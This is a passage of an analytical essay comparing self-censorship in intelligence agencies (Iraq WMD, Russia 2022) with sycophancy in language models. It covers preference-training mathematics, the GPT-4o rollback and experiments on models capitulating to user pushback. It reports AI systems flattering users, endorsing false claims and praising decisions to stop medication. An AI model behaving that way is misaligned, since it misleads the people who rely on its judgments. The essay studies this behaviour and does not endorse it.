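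This may well be true, but it doesn't explain enough. A similar paper in 1998 had expressed uncertainty with words like "probably" and "apparently". The 2002 drafters also dropped the admission that the agencies had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile, which they could have kept by rewording it. And they added that Iraq could potentially use biological weapons against "the U.S. Homeland", but left out the agencies' view of the desperate circumstances in which Saddam might try. They had separate, plausible explanations for some of these choices, but nearly all of the changes made the threat look more certain.

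The CIA started work on the public paper in May 2002, after a meeting at the White House and months before anyone requested the estimate. Using this paper and other documents, Prados (2008) argues in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that the campaign for war came first and the analysis conformed to it. The dates fit his argument, though they can't show what the analysts would have written without the campaign. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed to the estimate's unusual speed and to a separate intelligence operation that Pentagon appointees had set up, reportedly because they disliked the agencies' caveats. Carnegie wrote that it "strains credulity" to suppose that analysts felt no pressure to make more threatening judgments.

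Neither inquiry was well placed to settle this. Bush's order did not authorise the commission to examine how policymakers had used the intelligence, and the Senate left that question to a later report. When that report appeared, Rockefeller said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated or even non-existent, according to FAS's *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. A British inquiry examined policymaking and intelligence together, as War on the Rocks points out. That design is better for catching self-censorship, because analysts learn which answer to give partly from what leaders say in public.

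#### What happened to the analysts who found the error

Almost everything the agencies believed about mobile biological weapons plants came from one Iraqi source, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. In the summer and autumn of 2003, a WINPAC analyst investigated his story in Iraq and concluded that he was lying. The analyst told the WMD Commission that when he presented his case, his office director accused him of "making waves" and being biased. Managers later asked him to leave WINPAC. A colleague who pressed for a new assessment of Iraq's chemical weapons also had to leave. The first analyst said managers worried about how a retreat would look to the CIA's leaders on the "Seventh Floor" and to policymakers "downtown". The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004, but by March 2005 WINPAC had still not published a reassessment of Iraq's biological weapons.

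All of this came after the invasion, so it cannot have caused the 2002 estimate. But it shows how an analyst at the centre could reasonably expect to be treated for being right when it was unwelcome, and his colleagues could see this too.

The commission also cites an April 2004 staff survey in which 17% of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones. The figure was 23% across the CIA's analytic directorate, so WINPAC, the centre that was central to the Iraq failure, did better than average. Either this sort of climate was normal at the CIA, or people who have absorbed the consensus don't notice that it is hard to publish anything else.

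The Iraq intelligence failure most likely happened because most analysts believed what they wrote and the political climate made them less willing to test it. Sincere belief makes such a failure harder to correct, because an analyst who believes his assessment has nothing to complain about to an ombudsman.

### A model of the yes man

People can have reasons besides fear for telling a superior what he already thinks. The economist Canice Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that the incentive can come from ordinary attempts to get people to work. Suppose a supervisor wants a worker to investigate something but can check the answer only against his own opinion. A worker who has done the research will agree with a reasonably well-informed supervisor more often than one who has guessed, so it makes sense to reward agreement. But the worker then has a reason to find out what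 the supervisor thinks and shade his report towards it.

A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how large the effect can be. A leader wants to know how many months an ally's army can hold out. The analyst's evidence points to 2 months, with an error variance of 1. Variance is the average squared error, so the evidence is typically off by about a month. The leader's own opinion has an error variance of 4. The analyst doesn't know that opinion exactly, but he hears a hint that it is 8 months, and the hint adds a further error variance of 1. The errors are independent, and nobody has any other information.

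| | Value | Error variance as a guide to the truth | Error variance as a guide to the leader's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's evidence | 2 | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Hint | 8 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 |

The best way to combine two independent measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. If the analyst wants the truth, his evidence is five times as reliable as the hint, so it gets a weight of 5/6 and the hint gets 1/6:

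5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 8 = 3

If he wants to match the leader's opinion, the hint is five times as reliable as his evidence, and the weights swap:

1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 8 = 7

The swap is exact only because the evidence and the hint both have an error variance of 1. With other variances the weights would differ, but the report would still move towards the leader's view. A real analyst who cares about both accuracy and his career would report a number between 3 and 7.

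Even the honest answer has moved from 2 to 3, because the leader's opinion contains some information. This makes shading hard to police, since an analyst who has moved too far towards the leader can always say he was taking a well-informed view into account.

A shaded report gives the leader a wrong number and teaches him almost nothing, yet it seems to confirm what he already thought. If his opinion really is 8 and the analyst tells him that the evidence points to 2, he can combine the two and reach 3.2, cutting his error variance from 4 to 0.8. If he receives the shaded report of 7, he reaches 7.2, and his error variance is still about 3.5. He can do no better even if he knows exactly how the analyst is shading, because he cannot tell whether a high figure comes from the evidence or from a hint that the analyst misheard.

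In this example, the analyst can shade his report only if he hears the leader's hint. Without it, his own evidence is his best guide to the leader's opinion, so he reports 2 whatever his motives. A leader could therefore get better reports by keeping his opinion to himself. But in Rovner's account, the leaders with the most reason to want agreement are those who have already committed themselves in public.

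The supervisor could also stop rewarding agreement. Prendergast finds that firms may do best to avoid incentive pay for this reason, although they then lose some of the effort it would have encouraged. Secure jobs in an intelligence service involve a similar trade-off, since they protect a few idle analysts as well as those who report 2. Threatening security clearances has the opposite effect, because it makes agreement worth much more to the analyst.

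Prendergast's result is theoretical and doesn't measure how much real analysts shade their judgments. It applies best when nobody learns the truth in time to matter. The ally's army will eventually hold or collapse, but by then the analyst may have been promoted. Prendergast's argument holds even if the worker isn't afraid, or isn't human, and people who rate a language model's answers without checking them are in much the same position as his supervisor.

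### What analysts say when someone asks them

Direct evidence of self-censorship comes mostly from interviews and surveys. *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?* (Dictus, Shokh and colleagues, 2024) is a Pentagon-sponsored study of the relationship between policymakers and intelligence agencies, published by the research organisation RAND. It drew on interviews with nearly a dozen current and former intelligence officials and policymakers, some of them anonymous. According to The Intercept, the study concluded that policymakers most often introduce bias to minimise the appearance of dissent, while the agencies tend to introduce it through self-censorship.

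One former official said that the agencies get "tired of being bullied, then they withdraw". During the first Trump administration, when the president thought the agencies were working against him, analysts also wanted to avoid accusations of belonging to a "deep state". The study includes examples from the Obama years too. John Gentry, the critic of diversity policies, described "politicization by omission", in which regular updates left out subjects that might displease superiors.

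A dozen interviews can show that people recognise the pattern, but not how common it is or whether it is getting worse. Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024) makes roughly this complaint. The Pentagon had apparently asked whether trust in the agencies had eroded over time, and instead received an adequate primer on how intelligence gets distorted.

The RAND study also cites a 2015 survey at Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, in which over 65% of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis. The possible reasons included politicization, but also editorial disagreement and a mismatch with the existing analytic line. The survey asked what others had done to the analysis, so it would miss anything the analysts had left out themselves.

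More recent evidence comes from an annual staff survey by the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity. In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic that the number of staff worried about political influence on the objectivity of analysis had risen "significantly" since Trump's return to office, and that some respondents felt acute pressure to reach preferred outcomes. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* quotes the main passage. The CIA has not published the results. Harris heard about them from several people who knew them and asked not to be named, and he gives no percentages. The survey is voluntary, and it is unclear how many of the thousands of eligible employees answered.

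The respondents' reasons fit the account of how analysts learn what their government wants to hear. They were particularly dispirited that Gabbard had revoked security clearances, many of them held by people who had worked on Russian interference in the 2016 election, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026). They also mentioned a president who misrepresented intelligence in public and told his advisers to look for evidence of a stolen election in 2020.

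In November 2026 the Democratic congressman Jim Himes said there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitated to write on topics they thought might be controversial. He had read another survey that the intelligence agencies must conduct by law, and said it showed that the workforce had begun to feel real political pressure in 2025. Himes will chair the House intelligence committee from January, and his party is preparing to investigate whether analysts have censored themselves to avoid retaliation, according to *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. He has an obvious political interest in the answer, but he is also trying to declassify some of the internal reporting, which would let others check it.

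On balance, these accounts make it likely that analysts censor themselves and that they have recently done so more. They are much weaker evidence of how far this has changed what policymakers read. Worried analysts may be more inclined than others to answer a voluntary survey, or too worried to answer it. None of the surveys compares what analysts believed with what they wrote.

### When leaders choose loyal people

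The analyst in Prendergast's model has good evidence and shades it. A leader can end up with something worse, a service in which few people would recognise good evidence. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have modelled how dictators get there through choices that are rational at each step. Repressing his opponents makes a dictator safer for now, but it also gives him more to lose if he falls from power. He therefore puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence when he picks subordinates. Less competent subordinates make a disastrous decision more likely, and nobody who knows better is in a position to stop it. Repression and bad decisions reinforce each other until the dictator lives in an informational bubble, even if his government has plenty of formal institutions.

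The model doesn't require the dictator to be vain or stupid. He may know that he is getting worse advice and accept it to stay alive.

Russia before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 looks like a good example, although most of what is known comes from its adversaries. Three days before the invasion, President Vladimir Putin had his security council members say on television whether they supported recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, hesitated, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported making the regions part of Russia, which went further than the question, and Putin corrected him. The meeting was more a political ceremony than an intelligence briefing, but it shows a spy chief guessing at the required answer and getting it wrong. In March, CIA director William Burns told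 Congress that Putin's circle of advisers had kept narrowing and that questioning his judgment had not helped anyone's career.

The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was responsible for much of the intelligence on Ukraine. In August 2022 the Washington Post, relying largely on Ukrainian and Western security officials, reported that the FSB had commissioned polls in which many Ukrainians said they were ready to resist, but had kept telling the Kremlin that they would welcome Russian troops. If so, somebody between the pollsters and Putin softened the message, and fear would be a natural explanation.

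But the same officials said that, shortly before the invasion, FSB officers told informants in Kyiv to leave their homes and hand over the keys so that Russian personnel would have somewhere to stay. This suggests that at least some of the officers believed the forecast of a quick victory, much as the American analysts had believed in Iraq's weapons.

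## How training on human preferences makes models agree with their users

A language model's tendency to agree with users comes partly from the choices of raters who will never see an intelligence assessment, whereas a human analyst who slants a report has usually learned what a particular leader wants to hear.

A model first learns from a large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers, written by people or other models, so that it responds to questions. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.

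Preference training comes next. Suppose a user writes that he thinks the army on the border is only there for an exercise, and asks for comments. The model produces two answers. One agrees with him, and the other points out that the army has brought far more ammunition than an exercise needs. A rater reads both and picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices, the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines how often raters should prefer the higher-scoring answer:

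chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 0.5 higher wins about 62% of the time.

The developer then has the assistant write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer also penalizes the assistant for moving away from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and some bad answers score well on it.

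Training doesn't require anyone to find out what the army is doing. A rater who knows can reward the right answer, but one who doesn't has to judge by how convincing each answer sounds.

### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether raters favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the company's published comparison data and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters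 also favoured truthful answers.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored a well-written answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeable answer, but on the most difficult misconceptions the agreeable answer scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, to imitate what a highly capable but sycophantic model might write. That makes the result more relevant to today's models than its age suggests.

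Human raters had the same weakness. They tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, and the researchers did not let them look anything up. A policymaker who cannot see the evidence behind an assessment is in a similar position, with the added disadvantage that the belief is his own.

Preference training may not always make a model more sycophantic. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user said he liked, and to go along with a user who attributed a poem to the wrong poet. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the poem error less often and deferred less often to a user's mistaken guess. The models were also somewhat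 sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

### How tuning enlarges a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when tuning increases agreement and when it reduces it. They begin with a standard result about what a perfectly tuned model would do. If the untuned model gives an answer with some probability, the tuned model gives it with

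tuned probability = untuned probability × e^(β × score) / Z

Here β is the optimization strength, which sets how far the developer lets the score move the model from its starting point, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tuning therefore only reweights answers the model could already give. Because the weight is exponential, small differences in score can change an answer's probability a lot.

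The covariance result follows from this formula. Take any behaviour that an observer can measure in an answer, such as whether it agrees with a false view the user has expressed. Tuning changes the average amount of that behaviour by

change = covariance(behaviour, e^(β × score)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the untuned model's answers. In plain terms, agreement increases if the answers that agree tend to carry more weight than the answers that don't. Raters need not have intended this, and nobody has to reward agreement as such.

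When every answer either agrees with the false view or corrects it, the formula becomes simpler. Let p be the share of untuned answers that agree, A the average weight of the agreeing answers and C the average weight of the correcting ones. Then

change = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / Z, with Z = p × A + (1 − p) × C

Suppose an untuned model endorses the view that the army is only exercising 40% of the time, and that this view is false. Agreeing answers score 1.0, correcting answers score 0.5, and the optimization strength is 2. The weights are A = e² ≈ 7.39 and C = e¹ ≈ 2.72, so Z ≈ 4.59 and

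change ≈ 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72) / 4.59 ≈ 0.24

Endorsement rises from 40% to about 64%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means raters preferred the agreeable answer only 62% of the time. A fairly mild preference has therefore turned a model that was usually right into one that is usually wrong. If the developer doubles the optimization strength to 4, endorsement rises to about 83%.

The starting point matters as much as the raters do. With the same scores and an optimization strength of 2, the results are:

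| Endorsement before tuning | Endorsement after tuning | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 20% | 40% | 20 |
| 40% | 64% | 24 |
| 70% | 86% | 16 |
| 98% | 99% | 1 |

A model that almost always corrects the user will still do so after tuning, because it produces few agreeing answers for the reward to multiply. Agreement increases most in a model that initially agrees about as often as it corrects. With these scores, a starting rate of 40% leads to nearly the largest possible increase.

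This is bad news for intelligence work, because policymakers ask questions on which the evidence conflicts, such as whether an ally's army will hold. An honest model would often be uncertain about the answer. A general test of sycophancy might instead check whether a model agrees that muscle turns into fat, and a well-informed model will pass. Better models will know more facts, so they should drift less toward the user's view on questions with known answers, but they will still be uncertain when the evidence is ambiguous.

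Comparing average scores alone can also give the wrong prediction about whether tuning increases agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten is brilliant and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average score, and tuning at a strength of 0.5 increases it. At a strength of 2, tuning reduces agreement because the exponential in the formula gives the brilliant corrections so much weight. Likewise, a few very persuasive agreeable answers can outweigh many solid corrections.

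### What the experiments found, and a proposed penalty

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, a share that was similar for three reward models of very different sizes.

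They then had a reward model pick the best of several answers from a separate assistant. As the number of candidates grew, the winning answer was more often sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This is good evidence for the theory, because the researchers had measured the reward model's preference for agreement beforehand, on answers from a different model. It also means that the reward model favoured truthful answers on most of the questions.

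The direction of the effect is more certain than the 30–40% figure. The researchers got the agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user. This may also have made the answers warmer and more confident, and reward models may give warm answers higher scores whether or not they agree with the user. The largest of the three reward models had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and companies often use much larger reward models.

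Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction. During training, the developer would subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false view. The smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement is

penalty = (1 / β) × ln(A / C)

or zero if that number is negative. In the example it is ½ × ln(7.39 / 2.72) = 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing answers, so endorsement stays at 40%. They prove that, of all the tuned models that agree no more often than the untuned one, this penalty produces the one closest to the result of ordinary preference training. The developer therefore gives up as little as possible of whatever else the raters taught.

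Even with the penalty, the model still endorses the false view 40% of the time. The penalty stops preference training from increasing the model's tendency to agree, but doesn't remove any tendency it already had. The penalty also requires a detector that can recognise agreement, including when the model accepts the user's premise and chooses facts to fit it. Training a model against an imperfect detector may teach it to agree in ways the detector misses.

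The developer must also know which views are false. This is easy for claims about muscle and fat. For an intelligence service, the developer would have to build a training set from old cases, such as Iraq's weapons, and hope that the training carries over to questions nobody can answer yet. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

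One conjecture is that raters favour agreeable answers because they share the user's mistake. If so, the bias should be worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, since the rater then certainly shares the mistake. Asking policymakers to rate the assessments they had requested would probably seem like good service, but an agency that used those ratings to improve its AI analyst would be training it on this kind of data.

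### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that it had trained on ratings of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Users reported that it had praised decisions to stop taking medication (Georgetown Law, *Tech Brief*, 2025).

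OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In terms of the worked example, OpenAI had unintentionally raised the score of agreeable answers.

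OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, hedged with words like "may" and "likely", and the company never published an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs data. A shorter account a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not been looking for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, even though its own published rules for the model discouraged it. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

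The trial with users could not have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like agreement. A government that judged an AI analyst by how satisfied its policymakers were would miss the problem for the same reason. The equivalent of the expert testers would be a few experienced analysts who complained that the new system seemed too accommodating, even though all the measurements favored it.

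OpenAI could see by Sunday, April 27 that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any conversation. OpenAI says this mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when metrics look good. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

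ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them posted its most absurd replies online within hours. An assessment that leans slightly towards the minister's view would attract much less notice, and its few readers would have no earlier version to compare it with.

### How much of the blame belongs to preference training

Recent studies differ on how much preference training adds to sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at every major stage of training in three open models and found that it was mostly established before preference training began. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate more than doubled during preference training in another experiment, on the open model OLMo 3.

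In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation so far for such conflicts. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families and separated two behaviours that researchers often lump together. A model may defer to a claim in the question, or it may capitulate, dropping an answer it has already given when the user objects. Every pre-trained model they tested already deferred to claims, and did so more when the claim was attributed to a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. Capitulation was largely absent from these models and appeared only with later training.

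Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can be misleading. They measure how strongly the model favors its own answer before anyone suggests another, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes. The answer changes only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. Later training tends to increase the lead, so the final assistant may change its answer less often than the pre-trained model did, even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight. On close questions, where the lead is small, the claim could still decide the answer.

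Some deference to a professor is sensible because a professor's opinion is evidence, and a president's opinion may be evidence too. But a model that learned from human writing to give weight to important people's opinions will tend to defer to a president even on subjects he knows nothing about, whether or not raters taught it to.

The OLMo 3 result is even stranger. Its developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that adjusts the model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For most pairs, they had a large model write the chosen answer and a small model write the rejected one. They assumed the large model's answer would usually be better, so nobody judged the answers in these pairs. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) searched this data with several tools and found almost no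 sign of sycophancy.

The likely explanation is that the model learns how the two writers differ, including in ways that no single answer reveals. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The more sycophantic the writer of the chosen answers was compared with the other writer, the more sycophantic the trained model became. Retraining OLMo 3 on only these pairs made it more sycophantic than the original. With only the pairs that another AI had judged, less than half of the effect remained.

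Replacing human raters with AI ones doesn't reliably help either. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from explicit rules or other models might not inherit people's biases. But *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the judgments of an AI following a written constitution that explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the reward model still rewarded sycophancy.

So human preference is one source of the problem and may not be the largest. This does little to undermine the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which covers only what tuning adds to the tendency to agree that the untuned model already has. An intelligence service that wanted to buy a neutral model would learn little from knowing that the supplier had screened its raters carefully or had used none.

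### Yes men without fear

Prendergast's supervisor judges a worker's output by how well it matches his own opinion, as does a rater who can't check an answer. The worker relies more on hints about his supervisor's opinion when his own evidence is weak. Similarly, tuning shifts a model's answers most when the model could have answered either way.

But the worker shades his report because he expects a reward for it, so he may stop if a new director promotes people for candour, or if he is about to retire. The model received its rewards in training, and the tendency to shade is now part of how it produces answers. It will shade its answers even for a policymaker who wants the truth and would never punish anyone for telling it. Job security, confidential channels for complaints and a brave director all help human analysts resist pressure, but they have no effect on the model's tendency.

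The worker also has to learn one supervisor's opinions, which takes time and sometimes goes wrong, as it did for Naryshkin. A model has learned a more general habit of favouring the view expressed by whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that the bias can favour opposite views on the same topic, depending on the user's own view. A defence minister who expects an invasion and a finance minister who doesn't could consult the same AI analyst on the same morning and both come away more confident. A human analyst who agreed with both would risk being caught when the ministers met.

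Some remedies that work with human analysts also work with models. If a leader keeps his opinion to himself, a model has no opinion to slant its answer towards. But many bosses don't want to hide their opinions. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* suggests that bosses make their opinions plain because their own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. An official who needs a document that supports a policy will put that policy in the prompt.

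A service could also ask for candour directly. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the conversations that Claude 2's reward model was scoring, the reward model picked less sycophantic answers. OpenAI's emergency change to the system prompt also seems to have worked, at least in part. Instructions can therefore reduce the tendency even though training sets it. Writing them takes minutes, whereas changing an agency's culture takes years, but they can also be removed in minutes.

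The most thorough solution is to reward the model for being right. For mathematics and computer code, developers can check answers automatically instead of relying on raters' opinions. They can rarely do this for intelligence assessments, because the truth may emerge years later or never, and a correct warning sometimes prevents the event it predicted.

### Whether "sycophancy" is the right word

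Some researchers object to calling any of this sycophancy. A sycophant flatters powerful people to gain something from them. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that language models cannot have such motives because they have no interests and no notion of advantage. They prefer the term "complacency", meaning a tendency to leave the user's claims unchallenged because the training data and rewards favoured agreement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the word implies an effort to win people's approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived the behaviour. They suggest "agreeableness bias" or "response alignment" for studies that don't measure this perception.

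The objection to motives is reasonable, but sycophancy can be defined without them. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) count a response as sycophantic if the user has hinted at what he believes or wants, the response shifts towards that hint, and the shift makes the response less faithful to truth, evidence or proper correction. A human analyst could meet these conditions out of fear and a model because of its training. By this definition, the analyst in the earlier example is not sycophantic when he moves from 2 months to 3 because the leader's opinion is informative, since that shift improves his estimate, but the move to 7 is sycophantic. Li and colleagues have tried their definition on only 48 examples, and people applying it to real assessments would certainly disagree about the third condition.

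"Complacency" is also an imperfect term. It fits a model that lets a false premise pass, but not GPT-4o's enthusiastic praise or a model that abandons a correct answer when someone objects. Another problem is that in ordinary English the word describes an attitude. A policymaker who never notices that an AI analyst has deferred to him is in more danger than one who finds it fawning, so it is more important to measure the shift in a model's answers than whether users perceive it.

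If Germani and Spitale are right, a government looking for the cause of a model's agreement should examine the reward signals, the training data and the people who chose them, rather than try to make the model braver. Those people can be sycophants in the full sense of the word, and Germani and Spitale say that developers and executives may behave this way towards political actors as well as users. Their argument also weakens a common reason for trusting AI analysts. People who expect a machine to be candid because it has nothing to fear assume that agreement needs a motive.

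## What models do when a user keeps pushing back

A policymaker who dislikes an assessment can send it back, as Joe Kent did when he asked for a "rethink" of the judgment on Tren de Aragua. If he dislikes the next version, he can send that back too. Chatbot users do much the same when they reply "are you sure?" until the answer changes. Pushback is a user's repeated disagreement with an answer, with or without new evidence. A model capitulates if it gives up a sound answer under pushback that contains no new evidence.

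A human analyst who gets a draft back for the third time learns how badly the sender wants it changed, and may start to worry about his job. But weeks may have passed by then, giving colleagues time to support him and new reports time to arrive. A model replies almost at once, often with no new information except the objection. The policymaker can also start over in a new conversation, whereas a human analyst would remember the first attempt.

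### How hard the claim is to check

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to eight models from eight developers, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. The simulated user first asked each question neutrally. Over the next three turns he insisted on a particular answer, which was wrong wherever the question had a right answer, and finally asked the model to say plainly that he was right. The researchers ran 13 versions of every conversation. In one version the user only repeated himself; in eight he added a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to authority; and in four he added emotion. Two other AI models graded the replies, and human annotators agreed with their joint verdict on 118 of 120 sampled replies.

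The share of conversations that ended with the model adopting the user's answer varied greatly by type of question. These figures exclude conversations in which the model had given that answer before the user suggested it.

| Type of question | Example | Adopted the user's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | The capital of France | 1.3% |
| Puzzle, claim easy to check | One clue contradicts the user | 6.4% |
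| Unknowable quantity | The exact number of stars in a distant galaxy | 8.0% |
| Contested policy | Abortion law | 13.1% |
| Puzzle, claim hard to check | Several clues together contradict the user | 29.7% |
| Personal choice | A warm bath or a slow walk | 77.0% |

Yang and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by how much work it takes to check whether the user's claim is true. When nobody can check the claim, they explain it by guardrails, meaning trained habits that the model would break by agreeing. Developers train models not to invent figures or take sides on abortion, but they have no reason to train them to resist a user who prefers a bath. Agreeing with him also does no harm, so the 77% is not very concerning.

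The puzzles allowed the researchers to measure verification cost exactly. Each puzzle is a list of clues about who lives in which house, what pet they keep and so on. Suppose the user insists that the Dane owns the dog, and he is wrong. Then

verification cost = the smallest number of clues that cannot all be true if the Dane owns the dog

Refuting the claim can take a single clue or 16 in combination. The researchers asked two questions about each puzzle, one whose wrong answer could be refuted with a single clue and one whose wrong answer took several. All eight models gave in more often on the second question, by 7 to 43 percentage points. When refuting the claim took 12 or 16 clues, the models adopted it 48% of the time.

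Most of these models were deferring to a confident user when they had no good answer of their own, rather than abandoning something they knew. On hard puzzles, a model gave in 3.5% of the time when it could reliably solve the puzzle before any pushback, and 35.5% of the time when it could not.

As expected, more reasoning helped in that case. The researchers reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it replies. Both then solved nearly all the hard puzzles, and the rate at which they gave in on them fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna. Sonnet reached its length limit on some of the largest problems, so the comparison leaves out some of the hardest cases. More reasoning helped less with personal choices. Sonnet endorsed the user's choice 25% of the time, down from 44%, while Luna stayed at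 about 90%.

The user's choice of tactic made little difference. Plain repetition worked 15.0% of the time, emotional appeals 13.2% and fallacious arguments 12.9%. Of the final concessions, 84% first appeared after the user's first objection. If the same pattern held for government assessments, most of the concessions a policymaker could win would come after objecting once.

### Where an intelligence judgment would fall

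Yang and colleagues did not test intelligence questions, so where such questions fall on their scale is an inference. The questions within a single assessment would probably fall at different points. Whether tanks have reached the border is close to a known fact, provided the model has the satellite reports. Whether a foreign government directs a gang is more like a hard puzzle, because no single report refutes the claim and the analyst has to combine many. The Iraq case included both types. Anyone with the 1996 declaration could check whether the aluminium tubes matched Iraq's rockets, but checking whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme meant weighing all the agencies' evidence.

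The judgments that leaders care about most are usually difficult to check. For these, the 30% or 48% from the hard puzzles is probably a better guide than the 1.3% from known facts. Even the puzzle results may make the models look better than they would on intelligence work, because a puzzle has exactly one solution and a complete set of true clues, whereas an intelligence file has gaps and may contain lies. If the evidence doesn't contain a proof, a model can't find one even with maximum reasoning.

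Guardrails may not help much either. The models mostly refused to invent unknowable quantities, which forecasts resemble, but a model can change "probably not" to "possibly" without inventing a figure. A model can decline to take a side on gun control, but an analyst's job is to reach a judgment. The contested policies in the experiment were all domestic, such as immigration and euthanasia, and developers have had good commercial reasons to train models to be neutral on them.

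A limited search of research papers found no experiment in which a user repeatedly pushed back on a foreign-policy assessment. Related research is also scarce. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and identified only 12 relevant to evaluating AI for foreign policy. They point out that governments and suppliers both have reasons to keep quiet about how such systems perform, and that people often dispute what the right answer was in world politics.

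The closest thing to a test is *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), which examines models' first answers. It tested seven open-weight (freely downloadable) models on pairs of legal scenarios that were identical except that the aggressor and the victim had swapped names. All seven treated pairs of countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontested pairs. An AI analyst may therefore favor one side of a real rivalry before any policymaker objects, and it might be less resistant to pushback that favors that side.

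### Experiments in which models gave way more often

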